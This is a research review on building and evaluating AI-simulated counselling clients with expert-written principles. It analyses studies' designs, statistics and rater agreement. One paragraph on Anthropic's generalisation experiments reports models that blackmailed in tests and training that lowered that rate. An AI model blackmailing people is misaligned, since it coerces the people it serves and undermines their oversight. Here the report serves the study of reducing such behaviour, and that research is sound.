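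This result does not show that trained principles work better than prompted ones. Eeyore's experts supplied validation and preferences but did not write a constitution. The Roleplay-doh system in the comparison had the same profile and Roleplay-doh's checking step, but Liu and colleagues don't mention any principles that a counsellor wrote for these clients. The test therefore left out the part of Roleplay-doh that captures an expert's knowledge.

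Eeyore does suggest that examples of real speech help a model imitate a client's manner, which fits the results of Naous and colleagues on simulated chatbot users. Even this is uncertain. The study didn't test the stages separately, so the 250 expert choices may have added a lot or almost nothing. The data is also a problem for counsellor training because people who post about their depression have already decided to talk about it, and the data may include few who would rather not.

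### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In 2025, OpenAI used experts on a much larger scale to change how ChatGPT answers people in distress. Over a few months, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and gave general guidance. OpenAI also developed detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. It used these guides to train the model and measure the results.

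These guides are the project's closest equivalent to a constitution, but OpenAI seems to have written them itself and had outside experts review the definitions. The published account doesn't include the training procedure or the share of training data that came from the clinicians' replies.

| Difficult conversations about | Undesired replies from the updated GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Replies that comply with the guides, before and after the GPT-5 update (automated grading) |
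|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the more persuasive evidence that the replies got better, even though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But the ratings compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much the clinicians' guidance contributed. The automated grading compares two versions of GPT-5, which are more alike, but it measures compliance with the same guides that shaped the training. A model could therefore score highly by learning the guides well, even if the guides are wrong.

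### Specific and general principles

An expert who writes principles for training has to decide how detailed to make them. Kundu and colleagues tested the extreme case of a constitution whose only principle is to do what is best for humanity. They trained two preference models, one with labels based on principles about specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other with labels based on the general principle. Both models used the same questions and pairs of replies, so any difference between them must come from the principles.

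The general principle did nearly as well on some traits but worse on others, such as an AI insisting on its own identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. It also seemed to work only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle are useful, and they worried that a very short constitution leaves important value judgements to an opaque model.

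Lyu, Song and colleagues found a clearer advantage for specific principles in a model with only 1 billion parameters. They wrote four vague principles and a specific version of each. For example, the specific version of "Ensure access to critical resources" was an instruction to include crisis resources such as the 988 lifeline. Trained evaluators scored replies to 100 mental health questions, with a maximum of 50 points.

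| Model | Average score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1B, no principles | 13.74 |
| 1B, vague principles | 18.29 |
| 1B, two vague and two specific | 19.45 |
| 3B, no principles | 19.92 |
| 1B, specific principles | 24.08 |

The model with specific principles scored higher than both the model with vague ones and a model three times its size, but the test somewhat favoured it. One of the five scoring guidelines was about providing resources in a crisis, which the 988 principle requires. Even the best model scored less than half the available marks. Both studies used models that are now old, and a small model from 2026 could probably make better use of a vague rule.

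The case for specific principles seems stronger for AI patients than for AI assistants. A general rule such as "respond as a real client would" relies on how the model already portrays clients, which is what experts were needed to correct.

### How far the training carries over

If a model playing a patient has learned to hesitate when a trainee suggests that the patient ring his mother, it should also hesitate when the trainee suggests that he join a choir. The most detailed public evidence on this kind of generalisation comes from Anthropic. In those experiments, Anthropic used its own principles and aimed to train a well-behaved assistant, so the results are only a guide for people training AI patients.

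Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI behaved as it did, the rate fell to about 3%. The advice conversations matched the best of these results with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them was advising someone else on a dilemma rather than facing one itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit.

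They also trained models on documents about the constitution, written like ordinary web text, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

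This suggests that a counsellor should record why her client behaves as he does, as well as what he does. If a client rejects advice because it makes him feel blamed, a model that has learned the reason might also react correctly to a reproach that contains no advice. But nobody in these studies trained a simulated client this way. A guarded client wouldn't explain his reasons in his replies, as an assistant can, so they would have to go into separate documents about him.

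Anthropic's more recent comments are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves warned that they didn't fully understand why their methods worked and that other organisations might get different results. Anyone who trains an AI patient should therefore test it in situations unlike the training examples, including ones where the principle shouldn't apply.

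### Does it matter that experts wrote the principles?

Very little of this research can show whether involving experts makes a difference. Kundu and colleagues varied how general the principles were, but Anthropic's researchers wrote all of them. In the 2025 chatbot study, the researchers adapted the specific principles from published guidance, so the study shows an effect of wording, not of expert authorship. Eeyore and the OpenAI project both involved experts, but neither compared the result with that of the same training without experts. Grounded Constitutional AI used reasons and values from people who weren't domain experts.

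Gunjal and colleagues came closest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health questions for which physicians had already written criteria. They then repeated the training with criteria written by a language model and tested both versions on 1,000 other questions.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
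| A judge's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model, given a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the physicians' criteria did no better than training on criteria a model wrote using a reference answer. The gap of 1.1 points is probably noise, since the same paper reports 37.2% for another experiment with such model-written criteria. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the criteria for the test, which should have favoured the physicians' training criteria.

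The model's criteria scored about four points lower without the reference answers, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for expert guidance. This suggests that the experts' input still mattered. Experts may contribute as much by approving one good answer as by writing a rubric, at least on questions that have good answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their clinical detail, which a reference answer might partly restore.

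Methods for writing criteria automatically are also improving. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubricon* that a model trained with their system's criteria did 4.5% better on the same health benchmark than one trained with the strongest rival method. They still judge their rubrics by how closely the scores match those from expert-written rubrics.

Automation is harder for an AI patient because there is no reference answer for what a particular client the counsellor remembers would have said. The missing experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on a counsellor's principles and the other on principles that a model wrote from her scenario alone. Counsellors would then talk to both AI patients without knowing which was which.

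## Testing principles against a scenario-only prompt

Louie and colleagues ran a simpler comparison with prompted AI patients. Each of 25 counsellors rated two versions of the same patient, one prompted with only the counsellor's scenario and one prompted with the counsellor's principles as well. Five other counsellors then read transcripts of all 25 pairs without knowing which version was which. Both groups rated the version with principles higher, but the gap was about half as large among the five who read transcripts.

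### The two sets of ratings

Fifteen of the 25 creators came from the freelance site Upwork, four from 7 Cups and six from the researchers' university (three peer counsellors and three doctoral students in clinical psychology). Each creator rated the scenario-only patient after chatting with it for ten minutes, and the version with principles after spending 30 minutes refining it. Both ratings used the same six statements, several of which came from earlier research on actors who play patients in medical training.

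The creators knew which patient had their principles and might have favoured it for that reason, so Louie and colleagues asked five of them to act as third-party judges. The judges saw the two transcripts in each pair in random order and made 125 comparisons in total.

| Statement (7-point scale) | Creators: scenario only | Creators: gain with principles | Judges: scenario only | Judges: gain with principles |
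|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played the role authentically | 5.24 | +0.80** | 5.32 | +0.31* |
| Stayed in role | 6.32 | +0.08 | 6.29 | +0.09 |
| Resembled the remembered client (creators) or typical clients (judges) | 4.80 | +0.76* | 4.91 | +0.49** |
| Mirrored what made the case challenging (creators) or made it hard to give support (judges) | 4.52 | +1.00* | 2.13 | +0.22 |
| Ready to use as a training partner | 5.16 | +0.64* | 5.05 | +0.39** |
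| Would recommend to novices | 5.76 | +0.52* | 5.03 | +0.38* |
| Average of the six | 5.30 | +0.63 | 4.79 | +0.31 |

One asterisk means p < 0.05 and two mean p < 0.01.

The average gain was 0.63 points for creators and 0.31 for judges. Part of this difference comes from wording, because two statements had to be reworded for the judges, who had never met the client. On the four statements both groups rated, the average gains were 0.51 and 0.29, so most of the difference remains.

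The judges' difficulty ratings are the most worrying figures in the table. The researchers had asked for clients who were hard to support, yet the judges rated the scenario-only patients 2.13 out of 7 for making support difficult, and principles raised this only to 2.35. The patients may have looked easier than they were because an experienced counsellor was supporting them in the chats the judges read. Even so, trainees may not get much practice with resistant clients from these patients.

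### A first draft against a revised one

Creators had complained that the scenario-only patient ignored written traits such as "reluctant", but a counsellor could also have corrected this by revising the scenario. After ten minutes with the chatty patient, she might have added that he answers the first few questions in one sentence and changes the subject when someone mentions his father. The study didn't allow this, because it kept the scenario the same for the second chat. The scenario-only prompt was therefore a first draft, written before she had seen the model play her client, while the version with principles had been tested and revised for half an hour. The ratings can't separate the effect of writing principles from the effect of correcting the prompt after testing it.

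### Other explanations for the gain

Every creator met the scenario-only patient first, then spent three times as long with the version they were improving. The two chats averaged 13.0 and 13.6 messages, so most of the extra time went into feedback. By the second rating, creators had practised, understood the tool's purpose and put a lot of work into the patient. Any of these could have raised their ratings, although the longer session could also have revealed more faults.

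The judges avoided this problem because they saw the transcripts in random order. But their lower figure isn't necessarily correct, because they couldn't tell whether a patient had become more like the real client.

The judges also seem to have read the creators' own chats, which are a poor sample of how the finished patients behave. Creators were still adding principles during the second chat, so the patients' early replies followed few of them, which would understate the benefit. But creators could also rewind a reply they disliked and have the patient answer again, so the transcripts may leave out some of the worst replies. A fairer test would use new conversations with the finished patients.

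Choosing judges from among the creators weakened the blinding. Five judges rating 25 pairs make 125 comparisons only if each judge also rated her own patient, but those five comparisons would raise the average gain by only about 0.01, even if they showed the creators' full 0.63. The bigger problem is probably that each judge had spent 40 minutes with both kinds of patient. She might have recognised the shorter, more hesitant replies and guessed which version had the principles. Counsellors who had never used the tool would have been better judges.

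Shorter replies are another possible explanation for the gain. Scenario-only patients averaged 177 tokens per reply, while patients with principles averaged 120, about a third less. Replies got shorter for 21 of the 25 patients. Many counsellors wanted shorter replies, but a researcher who had never met a client could have written "answer in two or three sentences" for all 25 patients. If much of the gain came from brevity, principles would still be useful, but there would be less reason to pay experts for them.

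Louie and colleagues don't say whether the scenario-only patient also had the step that checks and rewrites draft replies. If it didn't, the two patients differed in more than the principles, and some of the improvement came from the researchers' own instruction in that step to show emotions indirectly. That share is probably modest, since the check left most ordinary replies unchanged.

### How certain the judges' gain is

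Louie and colleagues analysed the judges' ratings with a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of the principles from differences between patients and between judges:

*r* = β*t* + γᵢ + *u*ⱼ + ε

Here *r* is judge *j*'s rating of one version of patient *i*, *t* is 1 for the version with principles and 0 for the other, and β is the gain from the principles. The term γᵢ accounts for some patients being better than others, *u*ⱼ accounts for some judges being more generous, and ε is the residual.

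The model has only one β, so it assumes that principles raise every judge's ratings by the same amount. If one judge saw a large improvement and another saw none, the model would treat the difference as random error. That is acceptable for describing these five judges, but it overstates the certainty of the result for counsellors in general.

Variation between counsellors could make the 0.31 gain in authenticity statistically non-significant. The gain was significant at the 5% level, so its standard error was at most about 0.16. Suppose the standard error was 0.15 and the true gain varies between counsellors with a standard deviation of 0.3. With five counsellors as judges, this variation adds 0.3²/5 = 0.018 to the squared standard error, which raises the standard error to 0.20. The gain would then be only 1.5 standard errors above zero. The actual amount of variation is unknown, but some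 is likely because the judges often disagreed about which patient was better.

The study was also small for an effect of this size. The researchers chose the number of judges by simulating the study with a gain of 0.52, which they estimated from early ratings of 17 pairs. In the simulations, five judges were enough to detect that gain at least 80% of the time. But the gains in the judges' ratings were all smaller than 0.52, and under the same assumptions the chance of detecting a gain of 0.31 would be about 40%. The non-significant result for difficulty is therefore weak evidence that principles don't make patients harder to support. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects that do reach significance.

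Testing six statements also makes it more likely that some gains are significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0083, and the judges' gains for authenticity and recommendation would miss that threshold. The correction is harsh, given that the statements overlap and that five of the six creator gains and four of the six judge gains were significant without it.

Adding principles still seems more likely to produce a small gain than none. Wang and colleagues found a similar average gain of 0.30 points when they added principles to much more detailed client profiles in Chinese. It is much less certain how much of the gain depends on an expert writing the principles.

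### Four constitutions for a doctor

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, ran a comparison with a stronger baseline. They wanted a model playing a doctor to communicate better with patients, and used copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every part:

1. The doctor interviews a patient whose symptoms and history come from a short case description.
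2. A critic reads the conversation and gives the doctor up to 100 words of feedback, guided by one of four constitutions.
3. The doctor interviews the patient again with this feedback in its prompt, and the researchers keep the second conversation.

They then recruited 215 people online to compare pairs of these conversations. For each pair, participants chose the better doctor on six aspects of communication, such as involving the patient in decisions.

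| Constitution | What the critic received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best Practices | A long list based on a published framework for patient-centred communication | Best on building the relationship, decision making and responding to emotions. No clear difference on gathering or providing information. Worse than no constitution on helping patients understand how to look after their health. |
| Empathetic | Three guidelines about expressing warmth, understanding feelings and exploring them | Better than no constitution only on responding to emotions |
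| Doctor | An instruction to give a doctor whatever feedback it saw fit | No different from no constitution on any aspect |
| No constitution | An instruction to give whatever feedback it saw fit | Baseline |

The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score, θ, for each constitution. In this model, the probability that people prefer conversation *i* to conversation *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores of the constitutions used in the two conversations. They set the baseline's score at zero, so a constitution with a score of 0.5 would beat the baseline in about 62% of comparisons.

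The baseline controlled for the effect of revision better than Roleplay-doh's, in which the scenario-only patient never revised its responses. Here the critic without a constitution still gave feedback and the doctor still got a second attempt, so any difference between the four versions had to come from the instructions or from chance.

Chance is a serious concern, though, because the study had only two cases and so only eight conversations. The 215 participants could establish fairly precisely which of those eight they liked, but running the same prompts again would have produced different conversations. Spreading the same number of ratings over dozens of cases would have tested the constitutions better.

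The test also favoured Best Practices, because its six headings matched the six aspects that participants rated. This makes its gains on emotional aspects less impressive. Its failures on practical aspects are more notable, because the critic had whole sections about giving information and helping patients manage their treatment, yet the doctor improved at neither.

Redgate and colleagues suggest that practical skills require planning and an understanding of what the patient knows, while a model can imitate empathy by adding sensitive phrases. The word limits may also have contributed. The critic had 100 words to cover six topics, and the doctor had 50 words per reply, so a kind remark could easily leave no room for an instruction about medicine. Participants had no clear overall favourite, and many disliked wordy or very emotional replies even when they had rated those replies as more empathetic.

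The same division might appear in AI patients. A model can follow a rule about manner, such as using short sentences, within a single reply, but it must track the whole conversation to follow a rule that the client should open up only after the trainee has earned his trust. An overall authenticity rating could rise because the model followed the first rule, even if it failed to follow the second. Researchers should therefore rate the client's manner separately from how he develops over the session.

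### Five versions of the same patient

A study that could identify what an expert's principles add would compare five versions of each AI patient.

| Version | What the prompt contains | Most useful comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | The counsellor's first scenario | Baseline | |
| Longer scenario | The same scenario after the counsellor has spent 30 minutes testing and extending it | Scenario only | The value of more detail and a second draft |
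| Generic principles | The first scenario and one fixed list of rules for every patient | Scenario only | The value of telling the model not to act like an assistant |
| Model-written principles | The first scenario and rules that a model wrote from it | Generic principles | The value of fitting the rules to this client |
| Expert principles | The first scenario and rules from 30 minutes of the counsellor's feedback | Model-written principles | What the counsellor knows that the model couldn't work out from the scenario |

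Comparing expert principles with the longer scenario is also worthwhile. Both take the counsellor the same amount of time, so a difference in results would show whether that time is better spent on rules or on description. She could do the two tasks in random order, but what she learned from the model in the first session would still help her in the second.

The generic list should be a strong baseline that tells the client to keep replies short, avoid naming feelings, and not accept advice straight away. "Behave like a real client" would probably be too weak a comparison, since the Doctor constitution had no detectable effect. All three lists of principles should be similar in length, and every version should use the same checking step. For the two versions without principles, the check would use only general questions, such as whether the reply answers the therapist.

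### Evidence on the missing comparisons

No published study appears to have run all five versions, or to have compared expert principles with model-written ones for an AI patient. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 offer partial evidence.

A longer scenario could make a simulated client more realistic but less resistant. In *PatientAct*, Sabour and colleagues had three people rate each conversation without knowing which simulator had produced it. All the simulators used GPT-4o and talked to the same simulated therapist. PATIENT-Ψ, which has a detailed but fixed profile, scored 3.52 out of 5 for realism, while two simulators with thinner profiles and changing emotions or motivation scored 3.37 and 2.83. But when the researchers put their own client's whole profile in the prompt, instead of releasing parts of it as the conversation required, its resistance rating fell from 3.82 to 2.78. A client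 with more history in the prompt has more to disclose, and the model tends to disclose it. Tests of longer scenarios should therefore measure resistance as well as realism.

A project may also be able to get some of what counsellors want without asking them. For example, Ψ-Doh's clients gave shorter replies than PATIENT-Ψ's, although no expert had written principles for them. This possibility is the main reason to include a generic version.

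*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared generic and professional rules for models that answer medical ethics questions. It tested ten open models on 400 clinical dilemmas under four conditions: no constitution, a short instruction to do no harm, the American Medical Association's code, and World Health Organization guidance on AI. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 for respect for autonomy, avoidance of harm, benefit to the patient and justice.

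Averaged over the ten models, the short instruction lowered the overall score by 0.02, while the medical association's code raised it by 0.05 and the WHO guidance by 0.06. These differences are small, and the effect varied by model. The WHO guidance worked best for eight models but cut Llama 3 8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. Researchers studying AI patients with only one model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a whole type of constitution. The experiment had no model-written version, and the professional texts were general documents that nobody had tested on these models.

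The clearest comparisons of human-written and model-written instructions come from AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no extra instructions, with packages that people had prepared, and with packages the agents had first written themselves. In the three systems tested all three ways, the human-prepared packages raised the share of tasks completed by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12. Some self-written packages contained confident mistakes, but others went unused or took up effort the agent needed for the task, so the drop doesn't only reflect how well models write instructions.

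Testing can reverse the result. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out its instructions, studied the failures and revised them. On 83 tasks from the same benchmark, an agent completed 60.7% with the revised instructions and 56.4% with the human-prepared ones. The packages in both studies could include working code, so they were more than lists of rules. Even so, it would be unfair to compare an untested list from a model with principles that a counsellor had spent half an hour refining.

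That comparison is hard to make fair for an AI patient. Software could check whether the agents had completed their tasks, but it can't check whether a reply sounds like a particular client. A model could chat with the patient and revise its own principles, but it would rely on the same idea of a client that produced the cooperative patients. Giving the model as many revisions as the counsellor would still be sensible, because a project without experts would have the model do the revising.

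*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) trained models with an overall mark from a judge, criteria written by OpenAI's o3-mini, or criteria written by people. On the expert-level questions, the models scored 36.7 with the overall mark, 37.1 with o3-mini's criteria and 39.2 with people's criteria. On one other test, o3-mini's criteria did slightly better than people's. A current model might write better criteria than o3-mini, which is now old.

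### Running the comparison

All five versions should be final before testing starts. Counsellors who have never used the tool can then hold new conversations with each unlabelled version for the same length of time. Researchers can use five orders, arranged so that each version appears in each position equally often. A group of 25 patients would divide evenly, with five assigned to each order.

At the end, the raters should guess which version they talked to. If they can tell the expert-principles version from the others, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should say so. The researchers should also report reply length for every version. If the expert and generic patients write equally short replies and counsellors still prefer the expert ones, brevity can't explain the preference.

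Conversations with a skilled counsellor may not show clearly how the versions differ. In *PatientHub*, Sabour and colleagues found that simulators with similar consistency scores differed more when the therapist was dismissive. One simulated client could end the session, and with the dismissive therapist he left after an average of 5.1 turns out of 15. Some of the test conversations should include clumsy advice and empty praise, because trainees make mistakes and a rule about resisting advice has no effect unless someone gives advice.

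The number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the expected difference shrinks. If 125 comparisons are enough to detect a gain of 0.52, as in the Roleplay-doh simulations, a gain of 0.31 needs about 125 × (0.52/0.31)² = 350. The difference between expert and model-written principles could easily be smaller still, and a difference of 0.15 would need about 1,500 comparisons, or more if counsellors differ in how much they value the principles. Many raters who each judge a few patients are better than five who judge all of them, because additional raters also show how far the result applies to other counsellors.

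Few projects could afford this for all five versions, but a smaller study could keep the scenario-only, model-written and expert versions. The scenario-only version is needed because bad model-written principles might make the patient worse, and the expert's principles would then look good just by doing no harm. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested coding agents under three similar conditions: no instruction file, one written by a model, and one written by the software's developers. It also recorded the cost of each task, which would be useful here because the choice between experts and a model is partly about money.

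Higher ratings wouldn't show that trainees learn more. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 90 novices to two kinds of practice, but both groups used AI patients built with expert principles, so the trial couldn't test the effect of the principles. A training programme would need to assign some novices to scenario-only patients and others to patients with expert principles, then compare how the two groups do with the same human actor.

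## Checking whether other experts agree

The five third-party judges in the Roleplay-doh study gave slightly higher average ratings to AI patients with principles, but they barely agreed about which patients had improved. Louie and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha both for which version of a patient each judge preferred and for how far apart the judge had rated the two versions.

| Statement | Alpha for which version judges preferred | Alpha for the size of the difference |
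|---|---|---|
| Played the role authentically | 0.089 | 0.043 |
| Stayed in role | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Resembled typical clients | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| Made it hard to give support | 0.085 | 0.041 |
| Ready to use as a training partner | 0.209 | 0.075 |
| Would recommend to novices | 0.232 | 0.082 |

The researchers describe the agreement on preferences as low to moderate, which is generous because the highest figure is little more than half of the 0.4 that Sabour and colleagues call moderate. Differences in how harshly judges rate can't explain the low agreement, because each figure is based on comparisons between two ratings by the same judge.

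### A positive average with almost no agreement

This invented example has five judges and five AI patients. A plus means the judge rated the version with principles one point higher, and a minus means one point lower.

| Illustration only | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | + | + | + | + | + |
| Patient B | + | + | + | + | − |
| Patient C | + | − | + | − | + |
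| Patient D | − | + | + | + | − |
| Patient E | − | + | − | − | + |

There are 17 pluses and 8 minuses, so the average gain is (17 − 8)/25 = 0.36 points, and each judge's average is also positive. But the judges disagree in 22 of the 50 pairs (ten per patient), or 44%. Two marks drawn at random from the whole table would differ 45.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.44/0.453 = 0.03.

The average depends on how often judges prefer the principles, while alpha depends on whether they prefer them for the same patients. If the principles improved every patient equally, any remaining differences between ratings would be noise, and alpha would be about zero. Low agreement therefore doesn't invalidate the average gain.

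Measures of agreement can also mislead when most ratings are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated text extracted from legal judgments within one point of each other at least 89% of the time, yet kappa was unstable. The same problem may explain the agreement figures for staying in role, where both versions of the AI patients averaged over 6 out of 7. It probably doesn't explain the other figures, because the average gains were too small for nearly every judge to have preferred the same version.

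Low agreement matters most when someone has to make a decision about a particular AI patient. If α measures the reliability of one judge, the average of *k* judges has a reliability of roughly *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α). When judges rate how much authenticity improved, the average of five would have a reliability of only 0.18, and it would take about 45 judges to reach 0.67, a common minimum. So a training programme couldn't use five counsellors' ratings to decide which patients had benefited from their principles.

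### What the judges disagreed about

When judges preferred different versions, Louie and colleagues read their written reasons. The judges had often noticed the same behaviour but valued it differently. For one patient, two judges both noted that the scenario-only version resolved its problems too quickly, while the version with principles left the trainee room to ask questions. One of them still preferred the scenario-only version because the one with principles sounded formulaic and robotic. The patient's creator thought the version with principles "talks like an actual person would", with enough detail and no rambling.

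The researchers don't say how many disagreements followed the same pattern as this example. They also looked at judges' reasons only in cases where the judges disagreed, so it's unclear whether judges who agreed had the same reasons.

The counsellors' principles conflicted too. Twelve patients had rules about seeking solutions and three had opposite rules, while rules about being concise conflicted with rules about being disorganised. Some of these rules may be compatible. The theme of seeking solutions included gaining insight over time, so the same client could start by sharing feelings and ask for advice half an hour later, though the short practice chats would rarely have reached that point.

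### Different clients, different views, or noise

Counsellors may disagree because they are remembering different clients. Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) asked 20 mental health practitioners to try their patient simulator, Patient-Ψ. One wanted the patient to use more emotion words so that its feelings would be clearer in a text chat. Another, who worked with people from prisons, found emotion words unrealistic because those clients rarely used any. The Roleplay-doh judges had to compare each AI patient with "typical" clients, and they probably had different people in mind.

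Counsellors may also disagree about the same client because they hold different professional views. The best evidence comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 model-written replies to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to discuss the scales and practise using them. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for setting suitable boundaries, believing that a good reply had to state that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought a reply only had to recommend professional help and avoid claiming to be a therapist. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

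That disagreement is too consistent to be noise, but much of it comes from some raters being stricter than others, a difference that the Roleplay-doh comparisons cancel out. Jafari and colleagues go further and attribute the ratings to three coherent approaches, centred on safety, engagement and culture. This is harder to establish because only one psychiatrist represents each approach and the interviews took place after the rating. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it is difficult to check whether the strictest psychiatrist's ratings were consistent.

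The remaining possibility is noise, meaning that the same judge would answer differently on another day. Even specialists can be quite inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline cases. Neither Louie and colleagues nor Jafari and colleagues had anyone rate the same item twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement in their studies is noise. *CQA-Eval* (2025) did give experts some clinical answers a second time.

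### Agreement among clinicians in other studies

Clinicians can agree well when they judge specific behaviours. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians assessed how chatbots responded to simulated users, many of them at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on a 30-item form that covered behaviours such as asking directly about safety.

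Other researchers asked experts for broader judgements. In *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), 20 mental health professionals chose which of two simulated patients talked more like a real one. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated a model's counselling of simulated Japanese-speaking clients. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated how much replies soothed users or helped them see a problem differently.

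Besides alpha and kappa, the table uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Values of different measures aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What experts judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | Which version of an AI patient was better (5 judges) | Alpha | 0.046 to 0.232 |
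| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental health replies (3 psychiatrists) | Alpha | −0.203 to 0.209 |
| | | ICC, one rater | 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Specified safe and unsafe behaviours (3 clinicians per conversation) | Alpha | 0.77 |
| Hoang and colleagues | Which simulated patient was more realistic (groups of 5) | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Soothing and reframing (2 experts) | Weighted kappa | 0.80 and 0.69 |
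| *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* | Counselling skills (8–10 experts per transcript) | ICC, one rater | 0.03 to 0.26 |

The most useful comparison is between the two studies of mental health replies that used alpha. Bentley and colleagues asked narrower questions, but that may not be the only reason their agreement was higher. Their clinicians also worked for the same company and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. One answer on the form could also automatically fill in the next four answers, which may have raised agreement too.

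Hoang and colleagues set the task closest to Roleplay-doh's, and their professionals seem to have agreed more. But the researchers compared only simulators at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, so the differences should have been easier to see than the effect of a few principles. Experts also can't agree about behaviour that hardly ever occurs. In the Japanese-language study, the ICC of 0.03 was for handling a client's resistance, and the simulated clients hardly resisted.

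Percentages of agreement or disagreement must be corrected for chance before they can be compared with alpha. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a given criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, which is closer to an alpha of 0.2 than the raw percentage may suggest.

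Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in these marks. The researchers attribute 81.8% to physicians' differing and inconsistent reactions to particular cases. However, their model has no term for the individual reply, so that figure also includes real differences in quality between replies.

Their most practical result is that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Counsellors might therefore agree more about an AI patient if they first read a description of the client it should resemble. The improvement could be modest, since this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

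### Models as substitute judges

Having a language model rate simulated patients costs much less than hiring a panel of counsellors, but the model may rank the patients differently. The practitioners who tried PATIENT-Ψ found it more realistic than a plain GPT-4 patient. When Wang, Milani and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate the conversations, the results were reversed, and GPT-4 scored the plain GPT-4 patient highest. Experts gave PATIENT-Ψ an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism, while GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06.

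Yet GPT-4 identified the patients' core beliefs from the conversations about as well as the experts did, even though it could not tell whether a real patient would talk that way. Both judges are old models, and newer ones seem better. In the Japanese-language study, four model judges often rewarded replies for a respectful tone and quick planning even when they had little emotional depth, but Claude Opus 4.8's judgements reflected the experts' concerns most consistently.

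Hoang and colleagues' benchmark compares simulated patients with people in depression-related conversations on measures such as reply length, vocabulary and how quickly the mood improves, rather than asking a model for an overall rating. The people averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319. The benchmark's choice of patient matched that of the majority of professionals in 92% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.82.

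This is higher than the professionals' agreement with one another, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is a better judge than a professional. A majority vote is easier to match than a single person because it removes some individual quirks. The comparison also left out simulators with similar scores, and the reference conversations were crowdsourced or acted. A benchmark like this can detect when a simulated patient talks too much, but not whether it resembles the client a counsellor remembers.

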